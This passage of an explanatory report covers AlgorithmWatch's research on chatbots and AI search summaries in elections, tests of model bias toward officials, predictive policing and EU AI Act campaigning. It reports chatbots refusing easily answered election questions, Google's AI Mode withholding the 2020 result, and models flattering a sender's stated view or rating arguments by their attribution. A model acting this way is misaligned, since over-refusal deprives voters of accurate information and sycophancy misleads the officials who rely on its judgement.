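- GPT-4o was wrong about 14 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 about 30 per cent.
- Gemini was wrong 45 per cent of the time before the first two elections and 60 per cent before the third.

The models had particular trouble with little-known candidates and with a new party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht. Some answers gave the party made-up names or merged several people who shared a candidate's name. All the models reliably rejected calls for violence against politicians.

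Google objected to an interim version of these results. AlgorithmWatch had questioned Gemini through its API, an interface that lets other software use the model, whereas voters use the app or the website. Google said that the answers could not be reproduced there and that Gemini blocked election questions as intended (Marsh, 2024, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*). AlgorithmWatch largely accepted this in its final report, which describes the Gemini website as extremely effective at blocking such questions and says that normal users should not see the errors. The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what voters saw, but it is still relevant to anyone who builds a product on the API, which lacked the same protection. Google's objection also applies to the OpenAI figures, which came from an API, though OpenAI did not reply to AlgorithmWatch.

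Copilot was the only chatbot that the researchers could question automatically in the form that the public uses. It blocked about 35 per cent of their questions in August and about 80 per cent by the end of the study. AlgorithmWatch credits its research for this, writing that it "substantially" improved Copilot's safeguards in German. It had told the companies what it found before the September elections and used the Brandenburg election to look for changes. Only Microsoft's chatbot changed, and Microsoft was also the only company that worked with the researchers.

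That sequence makes some influence likely but doesn't prove it. Microsoft had told AlgorithmWatch that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, so it might have tightened the safeguards anyway as voting approached. Models also change for many other reasons. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models during the campaign. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the answers shifted noticeably with software updates and campaign events. An account from Microsoft of when and why it changed the safeguards would help to settle the matter, as would a check of whether Copilot began blocking questions about other countries' elections at the same time.

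It is also doubtful that voters gained much from the blocking. Copilot blocked about 80 per cent of questions on election procedures, such as when to vote, which have one easily checked answer. It blocked questions about parties and candidates less often, in some cases only 2 per cent of the time, although an invented scandal can seriously harm a candidate. Since at least nine in ten of the answers it gave had no clear error, and 93 per cent included links, many of the blocked questions would probably have received a useful answer. AlgorithmWatch itself asked for better safeguards around candidates and wanted chatbots to direct people to reliable sources written by humans. A refusal does the voter little harm if it includes a link to the electoral office, but without one it can make a settled fact look disputed. *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026)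 describes how, in October 2026, Google's search chatbot, AI Mode, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election, though it answered people in other countries. Google called this a technical gap.

The 2024 study also provided the first evidence of how many people might be affected. After a data request, Microsoft gave AlgorithmWatch basic usage figures for Copilot. In the four days around each vote, they showed a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. That is few for states with millions of voters, and some users may only have wanted to know the results.

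### Can such errors be fixed?

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had argued in 2023 that the errors were structural, because a language model chooses words by their probability and has no separate check on whether a sentence is true. They rejected the word "hallucination" because it makes errors sound like passing lapses. They also cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. From this they concluded that a language model can only approximate meaning and is bound to make errors.

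The theorem is poor support for that conclusion. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it does not imply that a particular chatbot must get an election date wrong. The point about probability is better, though it shows only that nobody can rule out errors completely. Voters need to know how often errors occur, which the theory does not establish.

Measured error rates fell quickly. Half of Bing Chat's non-evasive answers contained an error in 2023, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of Copilot's answers a year later. The two studies used different questions and standards, so the real improvement may be smaller, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-4o made about half as many errors as the older GPT-3.5 on the same prompts.

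Part of the structural argument still holds, because AI systems have difficulty with recent and local facts even though developers have made errors much rarer. In the United States, States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of how AI platforms answer voters' questions, found the systems badly suited to tracking newly registered candidates, because they rely on old training data and look up new information only occasionally. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, supplied 12.3 per cent of the 3,481 links they cited and was the dominant source for questions about candidates. Bing Chat in 2023 and the models tested in 2024 also had trouble with questions about candidates.

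### AI summaries in Google and Bing

Search engines show AI answers to people who never chose to use a chatbot. According to London School of Economics research reported in XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, 20.3 per cent of Britons use chatbots to look for political information, and 24.6 per cent get it from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's offices in Berlin and Zurich each studied such summaries in 2026.

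The Berlin office studied the September elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. In July it ran almost 4,500 searches through an interface that Google offers researchers under the DSA, so this time it did not have to get past CAPTCHAs. It published the study in German at the start of September and in English on 17 November. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google showed AI Overviews much less often for election questions than for non-political ones. Questions about polls never produced one, while questions about parties and candidates did 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Searches about Saxony-Anhalt produced fewer than searches about the other two states.

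AlgorithmWatch called this an "information roulette" and said the choice seemed arbitrary, but a rate of zero for polls looks like a deliberate rule. Clara Helming, who led the study, also believes that Google consciously decides when to show a summary. The milder criticism that Google does not disclose these decisions is better supported. Google told AlgorithmWatch only that its AI features are designed to be neutral and objective, draw on a wide range of sources and do not appear for every search.

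Almost half of the links in the summaries led to fewer than ten sources, and YouTube, which Google owns, appeared more often than average. Whether this narrows voters' choice depends on how varied the ordinary links for the same searches are. The summaries also often described candidates' positions in positive terms. *KI und Demokratie* (Spielkamp and Helming, 2026) criticises AI Overviews for sometimes giving a kind of voting recommendation. AlgorithmWatch suspects sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the person asking. But a neutral question about a candidate contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Party websites were among the ten most cited sources, so the summaries may have repeated how candidates present themselves. That would also be a problem, but Google could reduce it by choosing other sources.

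AlgorithmWatch's Zurich office and the University of Zurich studied AI search summaries around a Swiss referendum on limiting the population to ten million, which voters rejected by 55 to 45 per cent on 14 June. From 13 April, the office's software entered 456 search terms into Google and Bing twice a day from Zurich and Bern, in the four national languages and English. Hertweck counts 192,976 searches and 47,728 AI summaries in *Restricted (Over)view*. The published analysis uses a subset of more than 170,000 searches, in which Google gave a summary 43 per cent of the time, according to Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*.

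An independent Australian study found a similar rate. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at the ADM+S Centre (2026), which studies automated decision-making, found AI Overviews in nearly half of the political and news searches she examined. The two studies' searches differed too much for an exact comparison, but the similar rates make it unlikely that AlgorithmWatch's high figure was due only to its search terms.

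About a third of the sources in the Swiss summaries were balanced, and more of the rest opposed the initiative than supported it. AlgorithmWatch CH warns that this does not show which way the summaries themselves leaned. The warning matters because the advertising agency Feinheit analysed AI Overviews and judged them to be on the side of the initiative's supporters. Hertweck has the impression that summaries sometimes explain one side at length and mention the other only briefly, but her team has not yet measured this.

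Its coding was more careful than the Bing Chat study's. The team classified 638 links, covering 82 per cent of all citations, and at least two people independently coded 178 of them. They disagreed in some way on 47, about a quarter, and the lead researcher decided those cases. The comparison between search engines is weaker. Bing showed summaries for around 80 per cent of searches in the first days but almost none soon afterwards, possibly because Microsoft had detected the automated queries. Most of the Bing data therefore comes from a test week in which the search terms were still changing. Hertweck attributes the differences between Google and Bing to the companies' choices, but this gap in the data could explain some of them.

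These two studies show that AI summaries depend heavily on a few sources. In the Swiss data, about 78 web pages accounted for more than half of some 940,000 citations. Neither study produced an error rate comparable with the one for Bing Chat, so they cannot show how often AI summaries mislead voters.

### The complaint to the regulator

In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's Berlin office had already complained about AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German authority that supervises digital services. It did so as part of an alliance of NGOs, together with representatives of German media. AlgorithmWatch fears that people who read a summary will no longer visit the websites it draws on, which would deprive news outlets of the income they need to produce reliable information. It regards this as a systemic risk to media pluralism under the DSA.

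The argument is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch lacked Google's figures on how many people still click through. So it used the DSA's new rules on access to internal data, in the first week they applied, to ask how many users visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page, as AlgorithmWatch explained at the time. Writing after the June 2026 referendum, Hertweck mentions the complaint but no decision on it. In a case about a related problem, a Munich regional court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for false statements in AI Overviews and granted two publishers an interim injunction (Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026)). That ruling concerns false statements, so it does not help a newspaper that loses readers to an accurate summary.

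### Chatbots as advisers to governments

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch shifted its focus from voters to elected officials. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small tests of how language models respond to prompts that officials might write.

In one test, the model had to answer two emails about regulating AI and judge which position the evidence supported. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer, but the model favoured strong regulation when the email came from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and caution when it came from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. It stated medium confidence both times. AlgorithmWatch concludes that switching the politician reversed the assessment, but the emails also differed in content. Esken's office said it supported strong rules, Merz's office said it worried about their cost, and the model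 had instructions to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test shows a model agreeing with a stated opinion, and the researchers would have had to send the same email from both offices to isolate the effect of the name.

The other published example changes only the attribution. The model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the second attribution as implausible and lowered its rating for that reason. Doubting the attribution is reasonable, but the source of an argument has no bearing on whether it is sound. Many people would find an argument more convincing if it came from a habitual opponent. An official who checked the answer only for false facts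 would not notice that the attribution had affected the rating.

AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that the effects in these tests did not appear every time and that it did not measure how often they occur. It also had to guess what officials ask chatbots, because governments rarely release their prompts. Germany's digital ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

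In their existing guidance, governments usually tell officials to review chatbot output, but not how to spot a slanted answer whose facts are all correct. AlgorithmWatch proposed that officials treat every output as a first draft and record how they challenged or accepted it, and that their organisations discuss these experiences. It published guidelines for decision-makers in August 2026.

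## What has it asked of lawmakers on AI, and what did it get?

AlgorithmWatch wants binding law on AI partly because it found that most voluntary promises were unenforceable. In 2019 it began collecting ethics guidelines for automated decision-making from companies, governments and civil society. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reports that AlgorithmWatch had more than 160 a year later, of which only ten had practical means of enforcement. Companies mostly made voluntary commitments, and public bodies mostly made recommendations to other public bodies. Haas and Gießler asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce are worse than none.

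The inventory recorded what the guidelines contained, not whether anyone followed them, so it cannot show that the other 150 or so had no effect. It does show that the public had no way to enforce them. According to its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, AlgorithmWatch ran the inventory without dedicated funding and stopped accepting new entries in April 2024.

### Predictive policing and Palantir

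AlgorithmWatch has also gathered evidence on public authorities, above all the police. Predictive policing uses software and past crime data to estimate where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to commit them. In *Automating Injustice*, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann presents AlgorithmWatch's report on such systems in German police forces, criminal justice authorities and prisons, which found that many of the controversial systems lacked an adequate legal basis. AlgorithmWatch's German research also went into Statewatch's *New technology old injustice*, which compares Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

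The main objection is that such software can confirm its own predictions. In Berlin, a system called kbO uses past records to mark some neighbourhoods as likely crime spots. Police may then stop people there without suspicion, so they record more offences, which makes the neighbourhood look more dangerous. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Policing* adds that these tend to be places where minorities live and work. The mechanism is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that the size of the effect in Germany is unknown because the authorities publish too little about their systems.

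AlgorithmWatch also cites very low accuracy rates. Between August 2018 and March 2019, staff at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office checked about 94,000 automatic matches in airline passenger data and found only 277 to be correct. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 0.5 per cent of 23,631 crime predictions matched a reported crime. Patrols may have deterred some of the predicted crimes, but hardly enough to explain so low a rate. The manual check in Germany exists to catch false matches, so the figure is less alarming for travellers than it looks, but it means staff spent nearly all their effort on errors.

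Software from the US company Palantir lets police search and combine several databases at once, including records of victims and witnesses. AlgorithmWatch objects that police can use data for purposes unrelated to the one it was collected for, and that people who do not know about the analysis cannot defend themselves. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. The court objected to the legal rules, and Hesse still uses the software under a revised law, although AlgorithmWatch describes the decision as a ruling against Palantir's platforms.

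The police argue that Palantir's software saves time in emergencies. DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025) quotes a police union official, Alexander Poitz, as saying that it helped officers trace movements and quickly bring the situation under control after the attack on the Israeli consulate in Munich in September 2024. DW also reports that Bavarian police had used the software in about 100 cases by May 2025. The German journal Blätter cites a reform initiative whose members complain that police and intelligence databases are poorly linked, a problem people raise after every attack.

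This is a good argument for letting police connect records in an emergency, but a weaker one for Bavaria's law, which allows the analysis even when there is no sign of danger. AlgorithmWatch and 12 other organisations raised similar concerns about federal bills on data analysis and on searching the internet for people's faces. Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte* lists the safeguards they found missing, including a judge's approval, effective legal remedies and human review of the results.

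To help people who suspect that software has treated them unfairly, AlgorithmWatch has produced the AutoCheck guide for anti-discrimination advisers and an online form for reporting cases.

### The AI Act campaign

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in spring 2021. AlgorithmWatch argued in its response, *Draft AI Act*, that the law should cover systems based on their effect on people, not the technology inside them. It also renewed its call for a public register of authorities' ADM systems, whatever their risk. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, made overlapping demands. EDRi (2021) called for a complete ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public.

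In November 2021 the two organisations and eight others drafted a joint statement, which 115 groups signed. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists their demands. In AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition compared the AI Act's almost final text with those demands. The main results were as follows.

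| Demand | The AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban remote biometric identification in public | Bans live use by police, with exceptions, but allows searches of recorded images | Partly won |
| Make users of high-risk systems assess the impact on fundamental rights | Requires this of public authorities and some companies | Partly won |
| Put systems in use on a public register | Covers authorities' high-risk systems, but hides police and migration entries and leaves out private users | Partly won |
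| Do not let providers exempt themselves from high-risk status | Lets providers decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk | Lost |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempts systems used solely for national security | Lost |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predictions about a person based solely on profiling, but not predictions about places | Partly won |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, but not in policing or at borders | Partly won |
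| Give affected people a right to an explanation and a remedy | Grants an explanation and a complaint to an authority, but organisations cannot complain in the public interest | Largely won |

The impact assessments were among the clearest gains. The Commission's draft placed most duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. AlgorithmWatch argued that the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so whoever uses it must also check its effects. Lawmakers accepted the principle but weakened the duty. A user must list the risks of harm and say what it will do if harm occurs, but has no explicit duty to prevent it. Negotiators also removed a requirement to consult the people affected.

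The register partly addresses the secrecy that AlgorithmWatch encountered in its *Automating Society* surveys. A welfare office must disclose a high-risk system, but a police force enters only limited information in a section closed to the public. Lawmakers did not adopt AlgorithmWatch's most distinctive demand, a register of all public-sector systems regardless of risk.

The dispute over self-exemption came later, because the Commission's draft treated every use on its list as high-risk. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a filter that lets providers judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, which the coalition blames on industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's objection is much stronger against letting providers decide than against having a filter at all, since providers save money by deciding that their systems are not high-risk. Some filter is reasonable, because a program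 that sorts job applications by date does not need the same controls as one that ranks the applicants, and AlgorithmWatch itself had argued that risk depends on context.

Police may still use live biometric identification to prevent a terrorist attack, for example, or to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must first assess the impact on fundamental rights and, as a rule, register the system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. The coalition overstated its case when it complained that the Act legalises some live face recognition for the first time in the EU. Police had already tested the technology at Berlin's Südkreuz station, and no EU law had specifically banned it. The coalition's case on recorded images is stronger, because the Act does not ban searches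 of past footage, which can reveal where someone went just as a live camera can.

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which gives governments an argument for exempting it from the Act altogether. The coalition replied that the EU's highest court requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case. Without that check, a government could label a surveillance system a security matter and avoid every safeguard in the Act.

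The coalition also regretted that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had put a broad national security exemption into its convention on AI. The convention matters to AlgorithmWatch CH because the AI Act does not bind Swiss authorities. AlgorithmWatch CH has pressed for Swiss law to protect people better against discrimination by algorithms and to require public registers. AlgorithmWatch has also given evidence on AI regulation to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

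The public record doesn't show how much of the AI Act's text is due to AlgorithmWatch. Its *AI Act deal*, a December 2023 response to the political agreement, credits the impact assessments and transparency duties to "civil society organizations" together. The European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* credits hundreds of groups. These groups asked for the same things at the same time, often in the same document, and members of the European Parliament had their own reasons for agreeing. Drafts that traced a clause to AlgorithmWatch's wording, or accounts from negotiators, could separate its effect from that of its partners. The register offers a small clue, since the Act is closer to the coalition's request, which covered only high-risk systems, than to AlgorithmWatch's broader one.

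### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on it on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

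The amendment makes four main changes:

- Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing now start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.
- Providers that exempt themselves from high-risk status must still register, but no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system.
- AI in machinery comes under the EU's machinery rules and no longer directly under the AI Act.
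- The Act now bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies had worried about the August 2026 date because technical standards and guidance were not ready. The Commission presented the amendment as simplification. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the Council wanted to spare manufacturers from meeting similar requirements under two laws, and that Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, said the amendment would support legal certainty, innovation and growth while protecting fundamental values.

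In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch replied that the Commission should have supplied the standards and guidance instead of changing the law. It also objected that the Commission had consulted the public too little and had not properly assessed the effects. Its joint paper with eight other groups, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), warns that companies now have an incentive to sell systems before the new deadline. Systems on the market by then may escape the full duties unless they are substantially modified, while those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

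The two sides largely agree that companies lacked the standards they needed. That justifies some delay, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets requirements nobody has specified. But it does not explain why a provider should no longer publish its reasons for exempting itself, since writing them takes a few sentences and no technical standard. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for these providers. Without it, even regulators might not have known which companies had exempted themselves, so keeping registration was a limited success for the groups that opposed the change.

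The argument over machinery is more evenly balanced. The Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules, so manufacturers will still be regulated but will have fewer overlapping laws to follow. AlgorithmWatch is concerned that those rules deal with physical safety. A system that sets the pace of work on a production line can monitor workers or treat them unfairly without injuring anyone. Whether the new rules address this depends on what the Commission writes.

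AlgorithmWatch also criticised a provision that makes it easier to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. It fears that companies will come to treat such data as a normal part of AI development. However, it is often hard to show that a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The amendment requires companies to show that they need the data and to delete it afterwards, but the effect of these safeguards depends largely on whether regulators check.

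The new image bans were awkward for AlgorithmWatch, which was already campaigning against "nudification" tools. In the joint paper, it and its partners called the harm real and severe but objected to adding the bans to a law meant for technical simplification when the AI Act already has a yearly procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. They also feared that vague wording could cover consensual adult material, health information or general-purpose systems that others misuse.

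The groups could raise these objections and still oppose the tools, but they urged members of Parliament to reject the whole amendment, which would have meant rejecting the bans too. The regular procedure might have produced a more precise ban, but more slowly, and AlgorithmWatch's own dealings with X had shown how little the existing rules achieved in the meantime.

### The pause letter and extinction risk

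In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments. More than 30,000 people signed it. AlgorithmWatch refused to support it and called warnings that AI might end humanity "devoid of any foundation". Spielkamp said that such "horror scenarios" were designed to distract people from harm already happening, and called the risk of systems getting out of control extremely unrealistic. Müller argued that a pause would not undo the effects of billions already invested and would leave private companies to define what counts as ethical AI.

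AlgorithmWatch called the new AI models a huge step forward and warned that playing down their abilities would mean playing down their risks. It wanted the AI Act to make developers responsible for the data and designs they choose, not just the businesses that build products on their models.

AlgorithmWatch's position became more moderate in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities, as the sole focus of policy. They accept that future people matter but reject a stricter form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns.

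Loi and colleagues' main argument is that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future people gives a result larger than any harm to people alive today, so no violation of human rights can outweigh it. The 1 per cent is also a personal judgement rather than an observed frequency. They add that rights violations could just as plausibly lead to collapse, through the decline of democracy and then a failure to cooperate, yet longtermists give this chain of events far less attention.

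People who take extinction risk seriously can accept much of this and still disagree. They fear that a system far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, much as humans have wiped out other species, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably. This would kill everyone alive now, so it matters even if future people aren't counted. In May 2023 researchers and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports. Nobody has an observed frequency for a global nuclear war either, yet few people think governments should ignore it. The chain of events that Loi and colleagues describe lacks the same data.

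Loi and colleagues also accuse AI's leading proponents of treating AGI as inevitable, and argue that worrying about the distant future suits technology companies because it does not threaten their profits. Both points are fair criticism of executives who promise AGI while funding safety research. They apply poorly to the pause letter, because anyone who asks companies to stop must believe that stopping is possible, and it would have cost the companies money.

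The argument about attention and funding is stronger. Loi and colleagues note that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave $336 million to AI safety research, which is more than 150 times AlgorithmWatch's income in 2025. This helps explain why AlgorithmWatch sees AI safety as a rival for lawmakers' attention, though it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance.

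The two camps were closer on law than the 2023 dispute suggests. The Future of Life Institute signed the coalition's statement on the AI Act in 2021, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows that it, too, was promoting binding rules six months after the letter. The AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Spielkamp welcomed those duties in December 2023 but considered them minimal.
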